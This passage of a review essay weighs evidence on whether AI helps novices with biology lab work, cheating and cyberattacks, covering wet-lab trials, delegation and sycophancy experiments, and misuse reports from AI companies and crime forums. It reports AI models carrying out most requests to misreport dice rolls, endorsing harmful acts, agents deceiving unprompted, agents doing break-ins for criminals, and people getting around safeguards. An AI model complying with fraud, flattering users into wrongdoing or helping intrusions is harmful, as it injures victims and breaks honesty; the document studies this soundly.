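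A trial of this size would detect a true doubling slightly less than 30% of the time. The researchers estimated 36%, using a somewhat different calculation for a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would have needed more than 250 people in each group, over three times as many as they had.

If AI had made success five times as likely, about 25 people with AI would have completed the core tasks, compared with five without it, and the trial would almost certainly have detected the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues used a fivefold improvement as their example of an effect worth detecting. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not have an effect of that size on beginners' laboratory work, but it is poor evidence that AI did not double their chance of success.

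### Further along, but seldom finished

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for the difficulty of each task and the skill of each participant. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Zhang and colleagues had found a much larger gain on written questions, using models of the same generation.

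For the core sequence alone, the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1, even though fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it, because the calculation also uses results from the other tasks. That is sensible if AI helps about equally with every task, but the cloning results give some reason to doubt that it does. The researchers also chose this analysis only after the trial.

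The researchers also divided the last four tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps and behind only at the final step of cloning. These 21 results are not separate pieces of evidence, because the same people pass through one step after another and an early lead carries forward. In a statistical model that took account of how far each person got, the probability that AI users advanced further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

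People with AI were also more likely to start a task, which resembles the "onboarding" that Aguirre and colleagues saw in their trial of computer break-ins. The researchers suggest that someone who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually. That seems right if the person has a workable plan, but someone who makes quick progress on an unworkable one has gained much less.

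### Wrong choices and unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Participants began the cloning task by choosing materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. A chatbot ought to help most with this kind of problem.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that fewer people with AI had used a workable approach than the original data suggested. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several candidates, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. The 12 successes were 41% of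 the remaining 29 people, whose approach could have worked.

The 77 people therefore divide as follows:

| What happened in the cloning task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a combination or method that could not work | 31 |
| Used a workable approach but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Nearly half of the 65 failures involved a wrong choice, and only about a quarter occurred during practical work on a sound plan. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen well and then done as well as the others, about 13 of them would have succeeded, roughly doubling the number of successes. This estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also be better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate for the practical part "could be as high as" 41%.

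Their breakdown covers only the people with AI. It doesn't show how often people with only the internet made the same mistakes, so it is more useful for explaining why AI users failed than why they did no better than the other group. Some wrong choices may have resulted from participants' poor questions, but the transcripts often contained wrong advice, which the trial's researchers had also noticed. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the others, but their choices were correct about as often.

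Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models also handled badly written questions much worse, which matters for beginners, who often don't know what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is a reasonable prediction for the computer-based part of the task, where a correct answer would remove a cause of failure. It is less certain for the 17 people who had a workable approach and still failed.

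### How beginners used the AI

The AI group asked an average of 23 questions a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Aseptic technique, which keeps stray microbes out of a sample, is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. A chatbot that could watch someone work might do better, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph.

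Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment seems to have been with the AI rather than the work as a whole.

In Active Site's data, people who used the AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions internal studies in which beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and in which those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no numbers for these studies, so it is hard to tell whether the results conflict. A link between use and success would also be weak evidence that the AI caused the success, since persistent people may both ask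 more questions and do better work. But people in difficulty may also ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit in Active Site's data.

The researchers looked at whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning tended to do better at cell culture, and the relationship was about as strong with AI as without it. The researchers therefore found no evidence that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker beginners, but with 77 people in the AI group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

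### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller study suggested that AI helped more, though with far less certainty. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common exercise, and could try again if they failed. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

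| Result | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The AI group's lead also shrank to one person after the second attempt. Staff had helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap further by giving the internet group expert help it otherwise lacked. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the result is consistent with AI improving practical skill, but that the study was too small to establish this.

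In preparatory sessions, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They had expected it to suit beginners better than text, but people found it distracting, and some disliked its voice or its constant questions. It also invented details of the equipment, repeatedly telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

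A mistake by an AI that might be harmless in an essay can stop a beginner in the laboratory. A beginner told to press a button that isn't there can't tell whether the AI is wrong or the machine is different. Romero-Severson and colleagues see a possible safeguard here. A company could have its AI refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment, on the theory that beginners need this help most. But the refusals would also frustrate many students, and people could still find instructions on YouTube.

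They also argue that people and circumstances vary too much for trials like theirs to aim for statistical significance, and that researchers should instead record in detail how AI changes what people do. Their own observations show the value of this method, as do the notebooks from Active Site's trial. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and a close description of five AI users can't show whether they would have done worse without AI.

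### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The trials bear on an older dispute about how far a lack of tacit knowledge holds back would-be attackers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, draws on the history of weapons programmes to argue that this lack is a major obstacle. In her account, much tacit knowledge is held by particular people and teams, is hard to convey in writing, and is easily lost when an organisation is badly run. If she is right, better access to written instructions would help attackers less than one might fear.

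In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply for SecureBio that critics use “tacit knowledge” for skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. By their estimates, learning to follow a long procedure correctly or recognise a common failure takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices.

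Each year 7,500 students take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology, and amateurs have succeeded in home laboratories. This is good evidence that the basic skills are not rare or mysterious. It is weaker evidence about a person working alone, because students usually have supervisors and experienced people in the laboratory with them.

Active Site's participants had no such help, which makes their results a fairer test. More than half of those with only the internet succeeded at cell culture. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, and they concede that the result challenges this assumption. Success rates for cloning and virus production were much lower. Those rates offer some support for the tacit knowledge barrier, but the notebooks show that many people with AI failed at cloning because of a choice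 they had made at a computer, which better advice in writing could have corrected.

Jia and colleagues also assume that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their conclusion depends on this assumption, which no trial with harmless tasks can test. The two sides may also disagree partly because they have different goals in mind. Governments wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and rely on in war, while Jia and colleagues ask what a single dangerous outcome would take. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could be right about how difficult it is to develop such weapons without settling how difficult it is to cause a single dangerous outcome.

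The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI can supply expert judgement, which may be the real barrier. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next in each. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

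### Outside the trial

Active Site made several things easier for its participants than they would be for an attacker. It supplied a working laboratory with the materials in stock. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. The researchers warn that their results don't show that anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

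Other conditions made success harder. The participants had 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study at home or ask another person for help. An attacker could do both and keep trying for longer, although Righetti expects most to give up within a few months. The participants also used models from summer 2025, and got access to GPT-5, one of OpenAI's stronger models, only in the seventh week.

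Righetti, one of the trial's two senior researchers, published his reflections on it through METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thinks trials like this may understate what AI can do outside them, because many participants are slow to learn to use it well and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around a new model. He proposes repeating large trials about every six months to check what the quicker tests of models seem to show.

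Such trials are expensive, though perhaps less so than one might expect. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions and $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Staff time was a tighter constraint than money, since four people had to work on the trial full time for more than a year. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the participants were still at work.

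METR also stresses that the trial addressed only the danger of novices gaining skills they could not otherwise use. Trained biologists may well benefit sooner than novices, but studying them would require a different trial. They are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

### What forecasters expected

The results surprised most people who study the subject. Before they were published, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the three groups' predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

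| Median forecast of success at all core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The superforecasters expected more from AI than the virologists did. Their medians imply that AI would make success twice as likely, while the virologists' imply about 1.3 times as likely, close to the 1.4 that Active Site later estimated for a typical task. So the virologists mainly overestimated how capable beginners are.

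Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of opinion also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers and may simply have moved towards them. A modest change was reasonable in any case, because the trial had shown that beginners were less able than most forecasters had thought, but it could not rule out a doubling from AI,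 and much of the risk doesn't depend on beginners.

Most forecasters still expected AI to become more helpful, though slowly. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with new models was that the AI group would have a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. After these forecasts were made, Rodriguez and colleagues published their finding that newer models avoid several of the old mistakes, which is a reason to expect a faster rise.

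Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a new trial had found a much larger effect, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without it. Their median probability of a major outbreak caused by people rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the number of successful beginners rose fivefold and nothing else changed, this increase would imply that beginners had accounted for about a third of the original risk. The forecasters may have had a smaller share in mind, since a model that helped beginners so much would probably help experts and state programmes too.

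Righetti's panel of specialists and forecasters had reacted more strongly to a smaller improvement, raising their estimate of the yearly risk about sixfold. Differences between the questions explain at least some of this. His concerned only deliberate attacks, so the estimate excluded accidents that AI would not affect. The graduates in his scenario had also made a virus of concern, while Active Site's participants had completed three harmless exercises that fall well short of making one.

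## Experiments on whether AI makes people more willing to do wrong

Active Site's beginners did not want to make anything dangerous, so the study tested only their ability. Someone able to commit a crime may still hold back out of conscience or fear. AI could weaken that restraint by carrying out the act for the user or by assuring them that it is justified. It could also strengthen that restraint by arguing against the act. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, but only with minor dishonesty, everyday quarrels and opinions.

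### Moral distance

People find it easier to let a wrong be done than to do it themselves. A go-between increases moral distance, the separation between a person and the wrong they cause. A manager who demands better sales figures and doesn't ask how the staff achieved them can benefit from fraud without ordering it.

Economists had studied this before chatbots existed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment on sharing money in which people who had to pick an agent to decide for them tended to pick the least generous one. In another, people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with a person. But the paper also reports its own experiment, in which people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where a group must contribute money to avert a shared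 loss. Using a go-between therefore doesn't always make people behave worse, at least when selfish players may also lose money.

### Reporting dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of moral distance with AI, with 13 experiments in four main studies. In the first two studies, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

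The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, and randomly assigned how those using the machine instructed it. The second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to use the machine, and about half did. The results were almost the same in both studies.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
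|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Said what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the "moral cost" of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule that reports every roll of one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit only expresses a wish and leaves the lie to the machine. This doesn't explain everything, because people who wrote rules were also less honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Having a machine submit the false number may make cheating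 easier even for someone who has spelled out the lie.

The 15% honesty rate is close to what random choice would produce. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the totals reported instead, so random choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The machines in these two studies were also simple programs, and most people don't use a dial to instruct a chatbot.

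In the third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people gave rules. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked human agents to. In the fourth study, 695 people reported earnings subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The large effects therefore depend more on an interface that lets people stay vague than on whether the helper is a machine.

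That matters for agents because people can give them a goal and leave the method open. If an agent deceives someone without being told to, as AISI's test agents did, a user who benefits could say, perhaps sincerely, that they never asked for it.

### Helpers who seldom refuse

A person who needs help to do wrong has to ask someone who may refuse. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people in the dice task and 869 in the tax task, and paid them for doing what the writer wanted. Across the two tasks, the human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, while AI models carried out about 60–95%. In the dice task, the difference remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for machines and for humans, so it did not come from the way people addressed machines.

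In the dice task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. General reminders about honesty did little to stop the three newer models. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best, but only when it came at the end of the user's message, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a model of late 2026 would respond, especially to a request for help with a serious crime.

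The human refusals may be the more lasting result. Strangers turned down money because they did not want to take part in a trivial fraud. A criminal would look for accomplices who are likely to agree rather than recruit strangers at random. But looking for them is a barrier and a risk, since anyone who refuses may tell others. An AI agent removes some of that risk, although Köbis and colleagues note that using a machine may leave more evidence.

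### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what users had done or proposed to do 49% more often than people did. In response to statements about harmful acts, including lies and forgery, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side.

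Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either justified their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those with the chatbot that justified their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. Whether people believed that the reply came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to these judgements.

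These experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so they can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn, criticism made them more contrite, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found less of an effect. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

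This suggests that criticism produced part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured. The evidence is not conclusive, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, and because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often take a neutral reply as mild approval. The three-week trial also gives some reason for concern. People with the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They did not spend less time with other people, but they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with them, and those people might otherwise have talked them out of a bad idea.

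Warning users about a chatbot's flattery doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

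*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general drift towards extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot and some decided without one, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

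Their explanation is that even a biased adviser passes on useful information, and that users allow for the bias. When the chatbot was instructed to flatter users more, it brought people together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. This is reassuring about ordinary choices, but none of the 30 decisions involved a wish to hurt anyone. It is less reassuring about a person with a grievance, who may spend weeks going over it with a chatbot and may not want to allow for the bias.

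### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot can also weaken a belief that might be a reason for violence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their belief with a model that gave evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist facts.

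In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same three researchers later looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Presenting the conversation as a debate, or announcing that the AI would try to change people's minds, made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a moderate one. In a second experiment, 23% of those who had believed their theory came to think it more likely false than true, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something else.

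Talking to AI also reduced prejudice somewhat. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Among 1,224 people who believed such a theory, a conversation with Claude lowered that belief by 13 points more than a chat about working from home. Telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory had much less effect. Average attitudes to Jews did not change significantly, but they improved by about 7 points among the 266 people whose attitudes were unfavourable at the start. The effect on belief was weaker among the strongest believers, who are presumably the people of most concern.

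Hostility towards political opponents also fell after people talked to a chatbot, but most of the effect faded within a week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. One experiment gave participants a real choice between talking to an actual opponent for three minutes and spending the time contemplating their own death. After talking to the chatbot, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs.

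Only one of these projects measured support for violence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a language model about these theories lowered belief in them by about 7 points more than a chat on another subject did. In the Kirk experiment, support for political violence did not change, but it was already so low that it could hardly have fallen. The result therefore doesn't show that such conversations are useless with people who do support violence.

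Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. A model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when instructed to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when instructed to argue against it. A later correction more than reversed the increase. The standard GPT-4o was about as effective at promoting the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do so. A chatbot's effect on a hostile person therefore depends a good deal on the model and on the instructions from its maker or operator.

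### From a false report to violence

Small dishonesty in a paid task does not establish that AI has any effect on violence. Cheating a research budget out of 25 cents carries no risk and hurts nobody the cheater can see, while attacking someone means overcoming fear, facing the victim and risking prison or death. Feeling more in the right after a quarrel is also very different from deciding to hurt the other person. No comparable experiment on violence could ethically be run, because it would have to give people who might attack someone a chatbot that might encourage them.

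Another reason moral distance applies less to physical violence is that it grows when the machine carries out the act, and a chatbot that advises on a stabbing leaves the user to do it. The experiments on delegation are therefore more relevant to computer crime and fraud, where an AI agent can break into a hospital's computers or tell the lies itself. Even there, they apply more to an ordinary person tempted to pad an insurance claim than to a professional swindler, who has probably overcome his scruples already.

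Experiments on ordinary volunteers would also miss a rare effect. If a chatbot's encouragement pushed one user in a million into violence, a trial with 3,000 people would have a 0.3% chance of including such a person, but there would be a thousand among a billion users. The same trial would be just as likely to miss a chatbot that talked one user in a million out of an attack. Families and prosecutors have alleged that chatbots encouraged particular attackers, but a single case has no comparison group. None of these experiments supports or contradicts Righetti's assumption that better chances of success would make people twice as willing to attempt a biological attack, so it remains a judgement.

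## Records of criminal use from AI companies and crime forums

Volunteers in experiments seldom intend a crime, but AI companies and crime forums have records of people who do. The two kinds of record seem to disagree. Anthropic, which investigates and bans customers who misuse Claude, reports that these customers' attacks on computers are becoming more dangerous and require less skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied forums where offenders trade tools and advice, and found that AI had done little to help beginners.

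### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others in that year, but it knew enough about these to classify what their users had done. Guru and colleagues matched 13,873 recorded actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do.

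Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) used it to write malicious software, and 84% sought help with avoiding detection. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to another inside a network after breaking in. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code, which works as an agent, but Anthropic rated people who used only the ordinary chatbot about as risky as those who misused Claude Code.

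Because Anthropic sees only its own users, these percentages don't show that two-thirds of cybercriminals write malicious software with AI.

### How Anthropic scored the risk

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user was, how much Claude contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, but Anthropic added them so that an account would still stand out if one was absent or unknown. If the factors were multiplied, a user who built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. The score helps identify which users to worry about. It does not measure harm done, and Guru and colleagues warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

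The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If half the accounts came from each period, the margin of error on that rise would be about 7 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A change in what Anthropic noticed is more plausible. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Closer investigation could also uncover more evidence of impact, which would raise scores even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

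Other figures in the study make the rise harder to interpret. The median account used Claude for 16 kinds of technique in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and use for phishing fell by 8.6%, both small changes compared with the two-thirds increase in the share of riskier accounts. Claude became more capable during the year, so it may have contributed more even where users asked for much the same things, which would be a real increase in danger. Figures for each of the score's three parts over time would help to distinguish such an increase from better detection.

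Guru and colleagues also call lateral movement the best marker of a dangerous account, because the 54 users who attempted it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 overall. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, which gives such activity some of its highest weights.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that AI can now do work inside a victim's network that used to require technical knowledge, and can do it for less sophisticated attackers. It reports that the least skilled users applied about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. These figures count the techniques people used Claude for, whether or not they worked, so a beginner who failed at 15 of 16 techniques would have the same count as an expert who succeeded at all 16.

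### Attackers with little skill

A case from Amazon is better evidence about whether criminals who use AI succeed, because investigators could read the attackers' own notes. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers had left their plans, tools and victims' data on a public server.

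AWS judged the attackers' skill to be low to medium. They used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and suggest commands, and they reached a scale that AWS thinks would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team. They got in through weak passwords and other basic security lapses, and mostly failed against harder targets. When an AI-written plan didn't fit what they found, they struggled to adapt it or work out what had gone wrong, and moved on to an easier victim.

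In the formula for expected harm, AI seems to have raised the number of attempts, N, far more than the chance of success against a well-defended target, P. In RAND's trial, chatbots similarly seemed to help novices start a break-in more than finish one. Because so many devices are badly defended, a good start was enough to do widespread damage. However, AWS had no record of the same people working without AI, so the size of the gain is AWS's own estimate. Criminals had also automated simple attacks long before chatbots existed.

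Anthropic has described more successful attackers. In August 2025 it reported the extortion of 17 organisations with Claude's help, and in November it reported the largely automated espionage campaign. Guru and colleagues gave the espionage campaign the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. They attribute the difference to the software the attackers built around Claude, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and choose the next step. Hughes and colleagues are less impressed, noting that the campaign automated ordinary, freely available tools and citing a rebuttal that suggests many of the attempts failed.

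Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. One of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its main example is a French-speaking political activist who worked alone, used stolen access to Claude for a month, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations. The activist also built a search engine for personal data and published it so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement.

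Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat, but doesn't establish what the activist could do beforehand. Someone who can direct several AI agents and build a search engine may already have been a good programmer. Another group in the report included two undergraduates, but they studied computer engineering and one had interned at a security company, so their case is weak evidence about novices.

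Cases involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, are better evidence that attackers can break into systems without fully understanding them. One suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says the operators in such cases often may not understand the systems they steal from. They set a goal and leave the agent to work out the details.

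### Old methods and new abilities

OpenAI's reports have been more reassuring. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) states that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. The attackers were adding AI to their existing routines to work faster. One Chinese-speaking group, which OpenAI judged technically competent but unsophisticated, mainly wanted help with phishing messages and with correcting its code. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title again found that offenders typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts.

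The two companies may be answering different questions. OpenAI asked whether its models had given people anything they could not have obtained from public sources. By that test, a tutor who teaches a beginner only from published textbooks adds nothing, even if the beginner can do much more afterwards. A model can likewise provide uplift without inventing anything. Anthropic agrees that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, but argues that AI has changed the cost of the labour.

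It also warns against treating automation as a measure of harm. People still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to make money from it, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

### What forum members say about AI

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" and kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. The search terms also included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of these discussions probably have little to do with AI.

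They then analysed 3,203 discussions closely. Of these, they drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random from topics that a computer program had identified. An AI model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to writing code or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About a fifth of the AI model's selection was irrelevant, the finer labels were almost always wrong, and on its own the selection would have made coding with AI look far more common than it was. The 600 random discussions corrected this, but a sample of that size can miss rare events. If one discussion in a thousand described a beginner's success, a sample of 600 would miss them all more than half of the time. The researchers' wider reading makes it less likely that they overlooked many such discussions.

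They found that beginners gained little, largely because they already had an easier option in the ready-made programs and scripts available on forums, some for sale and some free. Some forum members warned that people who couldn't program wouldn't know which part of an AI's code had failed, or even how to ask for a correction. Experienced members mocked some of the attack tools that others had made with chatbots. Those who could already program saved time, mostly on routine code that wasn't specifically criminal.

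Chatbots advertised for crime did no better. Many forum members asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with these chatbots. People who claimed to have made one of them admitted that it was only a chatbot without restrictions and that anyone could get similar results from ChatGPT.

Safeguards on mainstream models were also becoming harder to get around. After late 2024, forum members complained that methods were difficult to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues are generally critical of AI companies, but they consider this compelling evidence that safeguards hinder criminal use on a large scale. The complaints fit less well with the audits in which professional testers got past safeguards within hours. Both findings can hold if safeguards that a determined person can get past still make it too troublesome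 to run a business on the model.

Many newcomers join a crime forum for company and a sense of belonging as well as for skills, and they learn to commit crimes from people they want to impress. A chatbot can replace the teaching more easily than it can replace the friendships.

### Spam and fraud

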